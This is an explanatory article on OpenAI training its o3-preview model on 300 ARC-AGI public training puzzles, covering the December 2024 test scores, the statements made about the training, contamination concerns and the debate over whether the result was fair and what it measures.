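# OpenAI's training of o3 on the ARC-AGI public training set

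## ARC-AGI's task sets and the December 2024 test of o3

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of grid puzzles that test whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. On 20 December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, announced that o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released, had scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% when it used roughly 172 times as much computation. The best verified result on those puzzles until then was 53.6%, which the foundation had reported two days earlier in *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In its account of the test, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the foundation disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, or 300 of its 400 puzzles.

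The score came from puzzles other than those 300. But the benchmark's makers wanted to measure how a solver copes with tasks it could not prepare for, and a model that has practised on 300 puzzles of the same kind has prepared to some degree. It was therefore unclear from the start how much of the record came from general reasoning ability and how much from familiarity with ARC. The same question later arose about a Google model. By January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that this model had probably absorbed a good deal of ARC data as well.

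The foundation now calls the model it tested in December 2024 o3-preview, because the o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was a different model. The released o3 scored 41% on the same unpublished puzzles at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

### How an ARC task works

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the benchmark under the name ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each task consists of a few demonstration pairs and one or more test inputs. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver has to infer the rule from these pairs and construct the output grid for each test input. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, each cell holds one of ten values,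 and the median task has three demonstration pairs. People usually see the values as colours, while a language model receives them as rows of digits.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* has a miniature task that fits into grids of two rows and two columns (the slash separates the rows):

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
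| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

In every demonstration, the input has a single non-zero cell, and that cell's value fills the whole output grid. Applying this rule to the test input gives 8 8 / 8 8. A solver has to apply the general rule rather than copy a demonstration, because none of the demonstrations contains an 8 or has its coloured cell in the lower right corner.

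An answer earns credit only if it matches the correct grid in shape, colour and position, so 8 8 / 8 0 earns none. The solver gets two attempts at each test input (Chollet's 2019 paper allowed three). Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who sits on the foundation's academic panel, explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that a set of 100 tasks can yield a score like 75.7% because some tasks have more than one test input.

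Actual tasks are larger and less obvious than the miniature. When Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, presented the o3 results on OpenAI's livestream, he showed one in which the solver had to count the coloured cells inside each yellow square and draw a border according to the count. According to the automatic transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, he said no AI system had solved that task so far. He also stressed that rules are not repeated, so a solver that has seen one task about filling in corners with blue squares will not see another. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, but they do share basic notions, such as what counts as an object, whether a shape is closed, and how to count. Chollet and colleagues call these "Core Knowledge" and hold that children acquire them before about the age of four.

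### The four task sets

Chollet made 1,000 tasks by hand, and the foundation now keeps them in four sets.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400, easier | Anyone | Teaches the format and the basic concepts |
| Public evaluation set | 400, harder | Anyone | Lets developers check their own systems |
| Semi-private set | 100, harder | The foundation, plus the companies whose servers process the tasks during a test | Scores commercial models |
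| Private set | 100, harder | A small number of trusted people | Scores competition entries that run offline |

In 2019 there was only one unpublished set, of 200 tasks. The foundation introduced the semi-private set in mid-2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*. Entries in the foundation's competition run on a machine with no internet connection, so the private tasks never leave it. But a commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o runs only on its owner's servers, so testing it means sending the tasks to the company, which could in principle keep them and train its next model on them. Many people wanted to see how such models did, so the foundation opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, which allowed internet access. It set aside 100 tasks that it was willing to send to companies, and did not send them the private set. ARC Prize now requires every provider to agree not to retain the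 tasks, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time.

The 400 public evaluation tasks were not enough on their own, because developers train language models on large amounts of code from GitHub, which holds the solutions to those tasks along with programs from past contests. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gave this as a reason why models tend to score higher on public tasks than on hidden ones. This problem is usually called contamination, meaning that test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The foundation therefore reported each leaderboard entry's scores on both the public and hidden tasks, and treated an entry as overfit, or too closely fitted to the public tasks, if the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points.

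Scores on the public and semi-private sets are only roughly comparable, because the sets are not equally hard. The foundation's current policy describes the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 as easier than the semi-private ones, and in 2024 Chollet and colleagues warned that uneven difficulty made scores on the different evaluation sets hard to compare. Even a model that had never seen either set would probably score modestly higher on the public one.

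The difference in difficulty between the training set and the evaluation sets is better documented. For *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues gave human volunteers tasks from both public sets. The volunteers spent an average of 4 minutes 19 seconds on a training task and 6 minutes 39 seconds on an evaluation task, and still did worse on the evaluation tasks. They also thought for longer before starting an evaluation task, 1 minute 37 seconds against 1 minute 6 seconds for a training task. The researchers looked for what made the evaluation tasks harder but found no conclusive explanation. o3-preview was thus trained on 300 tasks from the easier part of the benchmark and tested on the harder part.

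### How a model can learn from public tasks

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of internal values, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Published ARC tasks can enter training at several points.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code. This material can include ARC even if nobody selected it, because the tasks and many solutions are on GitHub. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the pretrained model on a smaller body of material chosen for a purpose, such as a few hundred ARC tasks with their correct outputs.

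In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a model attempts a problem without seeing a worked answer, typically writing out a long chain of reasoning first. A program then checks the result, and training makes whatever led to correct results more likely. ARC tasks suit this method because a program can check an answer by comparing two grids, and a model can attempt the same task many times. Looking back on 2025, Chollet and colleagues argued that reasoning models had become reliable in domains with enough relevant knowledge in the pretraining data and a feedback signal that a program can verify. The public ARC tasks can supply both the knowledge and the feedback signal.

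Mitchell wrote that OpenAI had "fine-tuned" o3 on the 300 tasks. In its own note, the foundation used both "tuned", which suggests fine-tuning, and "trained", which would cover any of these methods. It added that OpenAI had shared no more details.

All of this happens before a test begins. During the test, an ordinary model's weights stay fixed, and the remaining way to improve its answers is to use more computation on each task. Reasoning models such as o3 do this by writing longer chains of reasoning, making several independent tries, or both.

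### The test of 20 December 2024

OpenAI presented o3 on the last day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a promotional livestream series. Kamradt appeared on stage with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Mark Chen, its senior vice president of research. The foundation had tested the model on the semi-private set and the public evaluation set. It could not use the private set because o3-preview needed a connection to OpenAI's servers.

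At OpenAI's direction, the foundation tested o3 at two levels of computation. The model produced 6 samples per task in the low-compute run and 1,024 in the high-compute run, which the foundation's table labels "high efficiency" and "low efficiency" respectively. Mitchell understood each sample to be an independent query with the same prompt, and the system to submit the most common answer. This is plausible, but OpenAI had published little about how the system worked.

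| Set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | about 56,000 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about 46,000 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 |

The last column is calculated from ARC Prize's figures by dividing total tokens by the number of tasks times the number of samples. For the semi-private set, this gives 33,500,000 / (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800 tokens in the low-compute run and 5,700,000,000 / (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 in the high-compute run. The average chain of reasoning was therefore practically the same length in both runs. The "thinking longer" that Kamradt described on stage consisted of generating about 170 times as many chains, which raised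 the score by 11.8 percentage points. A task took 1.3 minutes with 6 samples and 13.8 minutes with 1,024, so many samples must have run in parallel.

On the public set, by contrast, the average number of tokens per sample falls by half between the two runs, and the foundation has not explained why. The samples may have been shorter, or the model may have produced fewer than 1,024 for some tasks. The cause can't be determined from the totals alone.

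The foundation has revised its cost figures repeatedly, most recently on 10 December 2025, and one of them does not match its stated price of $80 per million tokens. At that price, the 111 million tokens used in the 6-sample run on the public set would cost $8,880, but the foundation lists $66,772. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gave the cost as $6,677 on the day of the announcement, a tenth of the foundation's revised figure.

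o3's scores on both sets were far above OpenAI's earlier results. Kamradt's chart, which Willison (2024) recorded in *Live blog* during the event, showed the company's previous reasoning models, the o1 series, scoring between 8% and 32% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The previous record, 53.6%, belonged to Jeremy Berman, an independent entrant on the foundation's public leaderboard. o3's low-compute run stayed within that leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit and took first place. The high-compute run exceeded the limit, and Kamradt presented it as a demonstration of capability.

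With only 100 tasks, some of any difference in scores is due to chance. If one treats the tasks as independent draws from a larger pool, the standard error of a 75.7% score is √(0.757 × 0.243 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. The 22-point lead over Berman's entry is much too large to be explained by chance. Kamradt called it a major milestone that 87.5% exceeded the human threshold of 85%, but this 2.5-point margin is smaller than the standard error at that score, which is about 3.3 points. The 85% threshold is also a poor measure of human performance. According to Mitchell, it was an estimate from parts of the training set, where the tasks are easier, while two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

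The public and semi-private scores differed by 7.1 points in the low-compute run and 4.0 in the high-compute run, both within the foundation's 10-point tolerance. Comparing the scores can reveal whether a model has memorised public evaluation tasks. It cannot measure how much o3-preview gained from the training set, because practice with the format and its basic concepts would help on both evaluation sets. The foundation would have needed to test the same model without the ARC training to measure that gain, and it had not done so at the time of the announcement.

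## What OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation said about the training

Without that test, the only information about the ARC training comes from brief statements by OpenAI and the foundation. The foundation included a three-sentence note in its December 2024 post, OpenAI employees added a few lines on social media, and the foundation mentioned the training again in one item of a list in April 2025.

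### The livestream and the label "tuned"

OpenAI first commented on its ARC work just after Kamradt announced the scores. In the automatic transcript that Coconote published, a speaker from OpenAI calls ARC a benchmark "that we've been targeting" and says the company had been thinking about it for a long time. A qualification follows almost at once, but the transcript garbles it as "we didn't go do specif you the general". Listeners attributed the qualification to Altman but reconstructed it differently. One wrote that OpenAI "didn't go do specific work", adding in brackets that this meant work on ARC, and that the result was "just the general effort". Another marked the word after "specific" as inaudible and heard "the general rule" at the end.

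The transcript has no speaker labels, so it is also unclear whether Altman was correcting himself or Chen. In every version he denies having done something specific, but the denial is too fragmentary to be strong evidence. It would be true if OpenAI had never used the ARC tasks, but also if OpenAI had included them in a much larger collection of training problems without special treatment.

Nobody on stage mentioned the training set, and critics soon took up the omission. According to Willison, the chart shown during the event labelled the new results only "O3 SERIES". Chollet disclosed the training within about an hour. Willison logged the scores at 10:08 and linked to Chollet's post on the foundation's website at 11:11. In the post's opening sentence, which Willison (2024) copied the same day, Chollet described o3 as trained on the public training set.

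The foundation labelled o3 "tuned" on the chart in that post and explained the label in the note that gave the 75% figure. In the same note, it said it had not yet tested "the ARC-untrained model". The opening sentence gives no percentage, so someone who read only that far would assume that OpenAI had used all 400 tasks.

The foundation was passing on what OpenAI had told it. This is easy to miss in some retellings. For example, thezvi's newsletter post *o3, Oh My*, which collected reactions to the announcement, reprinted the foundation's note under OpenAI's name.

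### Replies by Chollet and by OpenAI employees

Chollet and several OpenAI employees said more in social media posts, which newsletters and forums quoted. Chollet wrote that the tested model was "domain-adapted to ARC-AGI via the public training set", and that this was what the set was for. He was judging from outside the company, but as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC data, meaning new puzzles of the same kind made by a program. A developer with such a program could train on many thousands of puzzles instead of 300.

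An OpenAI employee replied that Chollet was correct, and that "targeting" had "exclusively" meant including a subset of the public training set. Taken literally, this also excludes synthetic puzzles, though it is less clear whether it excludes altered copies of the 300 tasks. Rotating and mirroring a task's grids gives up to eight versions of it, so 300 tasks could become as many as 2,400 even without changing colours, and a developer might still describe the result as a subset of the training set. The employee also called "tuned" a strange way of saying that OpenAI had included ARC examples in o3's training, and wrote that there was no separate fine-tuned version and that the foundation had tested "just O3".

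Rhythm Garg, also of OpenAI, gave the most detail. In posts that thezvi quoted, Garg said that OpenAI used one "fully general" model for all its o3 evaluations and that the ARC tasks made up "a tiny fraction of the broader o3 train distribution". Garg also said that OpenAI did no additional domain-specific fine-tuning on the final checkpoint (the copy of the model's weights saved at the end of training), which means it did not train the finished model further on ARC before the test.

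The entrepreneur Emmett Shear then asked Garg whether anyone on the team had thought of ARC-like problems as something to improve at while designing and training o3. Garg said no, and that people at OpenAI saw ARC as one of many well-designed evaluations that helped them monitor progress. This is hard to reconcile with the livestream remark that OpenAI had been "targeting" the benchmark for a long time. Perhaps the people who tracked ARC scores were not the ones who designed the training, or perhaps "targeting" on stage meant little more than "hoping to do well on". Since someone at OpenAI chose to include 300 ARC tasks, Garg must have meant that raising the ARC score was not an aim of the training, rather than that nobody involved knew about the tasks.

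Another OpenAI employee, Nat McAleese, said that ARC and FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, were "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated" test sets. Training on the 300 tasks doesn't contradict this, because the foundation tested the model on other tasks. But McAleese cited o3's scores on both the semi-private set and the public evaluation set, and no strong guarantee is possible for the public set because its solutions are on GitHub.

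### The statements of April 2025

Six days after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize published an analysis that listed the model's differences from o3-preview. The foundation wrote that, according to OpenAI, the training of o3-preview had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". It also wrote that OpenAI had not directly trained the released o3 on ARC-AGI, but that "some indirect exposure is likely" because the benchmark is public.

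A forum commenter gave a blunter version, quoting the foundation as having relayed from OpenAI that the public o3 had received no reinforcement learning for ARC, "not even on the train set". The two versions would conflict if "no ARC training" meant that the model had never processed an ARC task. The word "directly" allows both to be true, because OpenAI could have left ARC out of the problems it selected for the released model while copies of the tasks remained in the web text used for pretraining.

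The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI's description of the released models and their safety tests, is compatible with this. OpenAI wrote there that it trained o3 on publicly available internet data, material from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It also described filters for data quality, personal information and harmful content. It did not mention ARC or a filter for benchmark tasks in that passage, so the card does not show whether there was indirect exposure.

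The foundation's reasoning about indirect exposure also applies to o3-preview, and to the 400 public evaluation tasks as much as to the training set. The figure of 300 is best read as the number of tasks that OpenAI deliberately included in training. Other ARC tasks may also have been in o3-preview's training data in some form.

### 300 tasks or 600

The December and April descriptions also differ in what the 75% refers to. In December it was the public training set, which gives 300 of its 400 tasks. In April it was "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that means all 800 public tasks, OpenAI would have trained on 600, including at least 200 from the public evaluation set, which is half of that set. If it means all 1,000 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, including the hidden ones, OpenAI would have trained on 750, at least 350 of them from outside the training set.

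This would be much more serious than training on 300 training tasks. o3-preview's scores on the public evaluation set would no longer have measured performance on unseen tasks, and the foundation's check for overfitting, which relies on those scores, would have been weaker.

Loose wording is the likelier explanation. The percentage is the same in both posts, which would be an odd coincidence if OpenAI had disclosed a new and larger quantity in April. Chollet, Garg and the employee who answered Chollet all referred specifically to the public training set, and Garg and the employee referred to a subset of it. The foundation would also have had good reason to announce a correction if it had learned that its published scores included 200 tasks from the model's training data. Instead, it mentioned the figure in passing, in a list explaining how the released o3 differed. The foundation edited the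 December post as late as December 2025 and kept the original wording about the public training set.

The scores alone don't show whether OpenAI trained the model on 300 tasks or 600. In the high-compute run, o3-preview failed 34 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, and the foundation published its attempts. If OpenAI had trained the model on half of those 400, most of the failures would probably fall in the other half. But checking this would require a list of the tasks used in training, which OpenAI has not released.

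### The stage of training

All the statements say that OpenAI trained o3-preview on ARC tasks, and they differ mainly in how they describe that training. "Tuned" and "domain-adapted" suggest a separate step that fitted the model to ARC, whereas OpenAI's employees described ARC as one part of a general training mixture. Both descriptions could apply to the same training run, since a model trained on ARC tasks along with many other problems does adapt to ARC to some extent. The difference matters more for when the training on ARC tasks took place. The table lists the possible uses of the 300 tasks alongside the denials.

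| Possible use of the 300 tasks | Do OpenAI's statements exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Text to predict during pretraining | No |
| Worked examples in a broader round of fine-tuning before the final checkpoint | No |
| Problems to attempt in reinforcement learning, with automatic checking | No |
| Further training on ARC alone, applied to the final checkpoint | Yes, according to Garg |
| A separate copy of o3, fine-tuned for the ARC test | Yes, according to Garg and the employee who answered Chollet |

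Outsiders had trouble interpreting the denials. One forum writer who summarised the announcement first stated that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on the ARC tasks, then corrected this to "no RL", then withdrew the correction. The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* more carefully interprets the employees as denying that OpenAI had made a special derivative of o3 for the test, and suggests that OpenAI could still have used reinforcement learning on the public training set. This interpretation fits the wording, since Garg ruled out fine-tuning "on the final checkpoint" but not training before that checkpoint.

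OpenAI most plausibly used the ARC tasks during reinforcement learning, although the evidence is circumstantial. Reinforcement learning suits tasks whose answers can be checked, as ARC's can, and OpenAI's reasoning models owe much of their ability to it. McAleese described o1 as a language model trained with reinforcement learning and said that o3 came from scaling this up further. The 75% figure also supports reinforcement learning as the stage, since a developer scraping GitHub for pretraining would have no obvious reason to collect exactly three-quarters of a set that is available there in full. Someone probably divided the 400 tasks on purpose. One forum commenter suggested that the remaining quarter served as validation tasks, which developers hold back to see whether training is working. But such splits are common in machine learning and would fit ordinary fine-tuning nearly as well.

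The April statements limit how OpenAI could have made the released o3. If OpenAI did not directly train that model on ARC, it can't have made it by continuing to train o3-preview, because there is no simple way to remove the effect of 300 particular tasks from a model after training. It must have gone back to a checkpoint from before it added the ARC tasks, or repeated the relevant part of the training without them. How far back it had to go depends on the stage at which it added the tasks. If it added them during reinforcement learning, both models could share the same pretrained starting point. If it deliberately added them to the pretraining data, the released o3 would need a different pretrained model, or at least an earlier version of the same one.

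A forum commenter considered these options but thought it more likely that OpenAI had somehow tailored o3-preview to ARC, mainly because the December test used more computation than any public version of o3 offered. But the amount of computation used in a test doesn't show what a model was trained on, and the suggestion contradicts Garg's statement that OpenAI used the same general model for all its evaluations. A separate training run is also unsurprising because the released o3 accepts images, while o3-preview handled only text. None of this explains why OpenAI left ARC out the second time. The company may have wanted to avoid another dispute, or the new mixture of training problems may simply not have included ARC.

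The foundation's phrase "the ARC-untrained model" suggests that a version of o3 trained without the ARC tasks already existed. Whether one did depends on the stage at which OpenAI used the tasks. If OpenAI fine-tuned a finished o3 on ARC, that version would be the model just before fine-tuning. But if the tasks were scattered through a long training run, as Garg's account implies, an exact counterpart would exist only if OpenAI had repeated the run without them.

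### Why a tiny fraction could still matter

Garg's "tiny fraction" is the only indication of how much of the training was ARC. He gave no number, and it isn't clear whether he meant a fraction of the problems, the tokens or the computing time, which can differ greatly. For example, if 300 of a million training problems were ARC tasks, they would make up 0.03% of the problems. If the model attempted each ARC task ten times as often as the average problem, ARC would account for about 0.3% of the attempts.

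The number of tasks also does little to limit the amount of practice. In the semi-private test, o3-preview generated about 56,000 tokens per attempt. At that length, one attempt at each of the 300 tasks would take about 17 million tokens of reasoning, and a thousand attempts at each would take about 17 billion. Either total is compatible with "300 tasks" and, in a large enough training run, with "a tiny fraction". OpenAI may have used far fewer attempts or much shorter chains of reasoning.

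The share of ARC tasks in the training data depends on how much other data there was, so it doesn't measure how much those tasks changed the model's performance on ARC. Suppose OpenAI trained one model on only the 300 tasks, and another on the same tasks plus millions of mathematics and programming problems. The tasks would make up all of the first model's data and almost none of the second's, but the second could learn at least as much from them because it would have more general skill. The tasks' effect depends on whether the rest of the data teaches the same things, and few other sources teach a model to treat rows of digits as pictures with objects, shapes and borders.

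The foundation designed its public training tasks to teach this, along with the answer format. A commenter on the forum post about o3 having "cheated" thought the training would certainly have taught the model how to output its answers correctly, and probably how to approach the puzzles at all. The post's author disagreed about the format, arguing that a good test can include an explanation of it in the prompt. The prompt given to o3 was short, and Kamradt quoted its instruction as a single sentence telling the model to find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid. Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI said he had simply written down a format he thought looked clean, and offered this as proof that clever prompting did not explain the score. That seems fair, but a model that has already trained on the puzzles also needs less explanation in the prompt.

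*Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), written by an OpenAI employee who was not working on the o-series models, praises the results as "clear evidence of in-domain generalization from training on very few examples", meaning that the model learned something from a handful of ARC tasks that carried over to new ones. This is an interpretation of the score. Without a comparison to a model that hadn't been trained on ARC tasks, it can't show how large the gain was. But it does show that someone sympathetic to OpenAI thought a tiny share of the data could have a substantial effect.

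None of this shows that the training had a large effect. If o3-preview had already learned about grids and basic shapes from its other training, the 300 tasks might have added only a few points to its score. Researchers have measured how much other models gain from small training sets, but Garg's phrase alone is consistent with almost any size of effect.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

When the foundation revised its December 2024 post on 10 December 2025, it kept the note that OpenAI had shared no further details. OpenAI had not said at which stage it used the tasks, how many times the training ran through them all, why it used 75% of the public training set, or which 300 tasks it chose.

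The most informative missing detail may be how OpenAI used the other 100 tasks. If it kept them out of training as validation tasks, it probably has o3-preview's score on them, and perhaps scores from several points in the training. Scores from before and after the ARC training tasks were added would give some idea of how much those tasks helped, although they would also reflect the model's general improvement over the same period. OpenAI may also have used the scores to choose between versions of the model or to decide when to stop training. In that case, all 400 tasks would have influenced o3-preview, even though it trained on only 300. Garg's comment that OpenAI used ARC to monitor progress fits this possibility, but he did not say which tasks it used.

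## Whether the training was fair and what it did to the score's meaning

OpenAI did not disclose the details, so people argued over what they did know, which was that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC puzzles before its ARC test. Some called this cheating. Others accepted the training but objected that nobody had mentioned it on stage, or thought that the score no longer meant what most readers assumed. These complaints need separate answers, because the rules could have allowed the training even if the presentation misled people, and a clearer presentation would not have changed what the score measured.

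### The rules on using the public training set

Chollet gave developers permission to train on these tasks long before o3 existed. In an early version of the GitHub instructions, which Ecosyste.ms has copied, he told them to use the 400 training tasks to prototype an algorithm or to train it "to acquire ARC-relevant cognitive priors". These priors are the Core Knowledge notions that a solver should have before it sees a task. Chollet and colleagues say the training tasks expose a solver to all the priors it needs for the rest of the benchmark.

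ARC Prize did not tighten this rule after the dispute over o3. It later described the training set on its ARC-AGI-1 page as "a playground to train your system". Its GitHub instructions for *ARC-AGI-2*, the harder 2025 successor, also allow developers to train AI models on the 1,000 public training tasks. If the foundation had thought that OpenAI exploited a loophole, the new benchmark would have been the obvious place to close it.

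ARC Prize gives stricter instructions for the evaluation tasks. In its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, it asks developers not to let information from the public evaluation set leak into their algorithm, for example by reading the tasks during development or by repeatedly changing the algorithm in response to its evaluation score. The second example would cover a laboratory that kept adjusting a model until its score on those tasks went up. Garg's comment about monitoring progress does not show whether OpenAI did this.

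For the hidden tasks, ARC Prize follows the principle that the test taker must not know what the test will be. One forum commenter suspected that OpenAI had kept the semi-private tasks from tests of its earlier models and trained o3 on them. That would have been cheating by any standard, but the commenter's only evidence was that OpenAI had the opportunity and a motive. The scores are slight evidence against the suspicion, because o3-preview did worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public evaluation tasks, and with 6 samples it failed about a quarter of the semi-private ones.

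No prize money was at stake either. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that o3-preview could not attempt the private set, on which a program had to score 85% within 12 hours to win the $600,000 grand prize. The winner also had to publish the program's code.

The charge of cheating came mainly from a forum post that made it in the title. Within hours, its author removed the accusation, put the word in quotation marks and apologised, conceding that a public training set is there to train on. A commenter had pointed out that OpenAI did what the test specified and did not even use the whole set. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about large language models, accepted in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that the foundation had run the test legitimately under its own rules.

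### What viewers of the livestream could have known

Marcus objected to the presentation. He thought an average viewer could have believed that o3 "took the test cold, with a few sample items, like a human would". This is an easy mistake to make because every ARC task comes with a few sample items, its demonstration pairs. A viewer who heard that the model works out a rule from examples had no reason to suspect that it had also trained on 300 other puzzles. Marcus added that Altman's half-audible denial of specific work made the confusion worse.

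Chollet disclosed the training about an hour later, so the foundation's post didn't conceal it, but that doesn't help people who only watched the video or read news based on it. The foundation is also partly responsible for the video. Its full report, including the disclosure, was ready so soon afterwards that Kamradt probably knew about the training when he presented the scores.

Marcus acknowledged that such training is "not uncommon in the field". Machine learning researchers consider training on a training set ordinary, which may be why nobody on stage mentioned it. But OpenAI was presenting to a general audience, and the benchmark's main appeal is that each puzzle is new to the solver. One sentence would have prevented the misunderstanding, so it seems fair to me to criticize the livestream for omitting it and to expect that disclosure at such events.

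Apart from the training, the charts made o3's lead over other systems look larger than it was. According to Marcus, both OpenAI's chart and Chollet's left out rival results, including one from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT that lay about halfway between o1 and o3. ARC Prize did mention near the end of its post that a large ensemble of competition entries, which combines many programs' answers, could reach 81% on the private set. That is higher than o3-preview's score with 6 samples, although the two figures come from different sets of hidden tasks.

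### Whether a capable solver should need practice

The rules put no limit on how much a developer may train on the public tasks. Chollet's 2019 paper sets a stricter standard. He argued that developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that skill acquired this way hides how well the system itself generalises. He therefore wanted ARC to measure developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. A chess program can handle positions it has never seen, but it doesn't meet this standard because its developers knew the game and prepared the program for it.

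o3-preview meets the standard in one respect and falls short in another. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI had not seen the rules behind the 100 scored tasks. But it did know that they would be small coloured grids with a few demonstrations each, and it had given the model 300 solved examples of that kind of problem. ARC Prize warns that when a system has extensive task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score measures the developer's cleverness. It does not say how much knowledge is "extensive".

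Before o3 appeared, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Chollet whether a score of 80% within a year would show that language models were on track to general intelligence. Chollet doubted that it would happen, and said that it would also matter how the model had achieved the score. He said that a model trained on "millions or billions of puzzles similar to ARC" would still be relying on memorization, because some of the training puzzles would overlap with the test. o3-preview passed 80% within the year, but if OpenAI generated no synthetic puzzles, it trained the model on far fewer puzzles than Chollet had in mind.

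Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was still disappointed. In a post that Marcus quoted, he acknowledged the argument that training on a training set is normal, but he had hoped that models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the breadth of human abilities, would no longer need task-specific training. Mitchell took a similar view of what makes ARC interesting. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, she listed three assumptions she drew from Chollet's paper: a solver should need little or no training on the domain, need only a few demonstrations per task, and use computation sparingly.

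Mitchell wrote that the winners of the 2024 competition had violated all three assumptions, which left her "a bit disappointed", so she wasn't singling out OpenAI. With o3, she put more weight on the computation than on the training. She discussed the training in a footnote, where she asked whether the model could do as well without it.

Both objections depend on the point in that footnote. Wolf and Mitchell wrote about what a system should *need*, but the December test didn't show whether o3-preview needed the training it was given. If it would have scored nearly as well without the 300 tasks, it would satisfy Mitchell's assumption about training. If it would have scored only about as well as o1, both objections would be strong.

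Defenders of the result replied that people practise too. One forum commenter noted that humans need practice or instruction for almost every valuable task, and that nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. The human results on ARC also include some learning, because volunteers remember earlier puzzles. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a solver with no relevant experience. It is weaker against Marcus, who objected to the amount of training because he thought hundreds of examples were not comparable to what people require.

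How well people do without practice was less certain than either side tended to assume. In an earlier post, *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Mitchell quoted Chollet's claim that a typical person can solve most of the evaluation tasks without training, and said she knew of no test of it. In the o3 announcement, ARC Prize predicted that a smart person would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 with no training. The average in the foundation's own sample was 66% on the public evaluation tasks, according to the instructions for *ARC-AGI-2*. These figures don't support the idea that untrained people find the puzzles trivial, though a smart person may well do much better than average.

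The forum post gives another answer to the comparison with human practice. People can decide for themselves that they need to practise, and they can learn from test questions without seeing the correct answers, whereas o3 depended on OpenAI's staff to choose the tasks and run the training. If a job required countless skills as unfamiliar to the model as ARC puzzles, someone would have to arrange training for each of them. This is a serious argument against treating the score as evidence of AGI, but Chollet had rejected that reading in the announcement, where he wrote that o3 still failed some very easy tasks and that he did not think it was AGI.

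A narrower defence is that the scored tasks follow different rules from the training tasks, so knowing the answers to the 300 puzzles doesn't reveal the answers to the other 100. One commenter called this the whole point of the test. Another doubted that the two sets were so separate and compared ARC to a non-verbal IQ test. Questions on such tests resemble one another, and someone who studies them can learn habits that help with new ones, such as checking for symmetry or counting the objects first. These habits are more general than the rule of any one puzzle, but much narrower than general intelligence.

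Mitchell illustrated the same concern with a program DeepMind trained to play the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The program played well, but its performance collapsed when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned to react to particular arrangements of pixels without learning the concept of a paddle. Mitchell proposed testing whether o3 had learned real concepts by giving it variations of a task, new tasks that use the same concept, and tasks outside ARC that use the same concepts.

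Testing on the semi-private set can't settle that question, since all its tasks share the format of the training set. The score does support the claim that o3-preview could work out unfamiliar rules in ARC puzzles. ARC Prize went further when it called o3 "a system capable of adapting to tasks it has never encountered before". This is true of the individual puzzles, but the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task.

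### Comparing o3-preview with other systems

The forum author withdrew the word "cheated" but still objected that other AI models had not trained on ARC-like questions, so it was misleading to set o3's score beside theirs without a caveat. Commenters replied that earlier leaders had trained on ARC far more heavily, and that one had continued training on ARC tasks during the test. The two sides were comparing o3 with different systems, as the table shows.

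| | General model | Solver built for ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ARC tasks | o3-preview: 75.7% with 6 samples, 87.5% with 1,024 | Best 2024 competition entries: about 55%; large ensemble of entries: 81% |
| Not known to have trained on ARC tasks | GPT-4o: 5%; o1 series: 8% to 32% | Brute-force program search: up to 50% |

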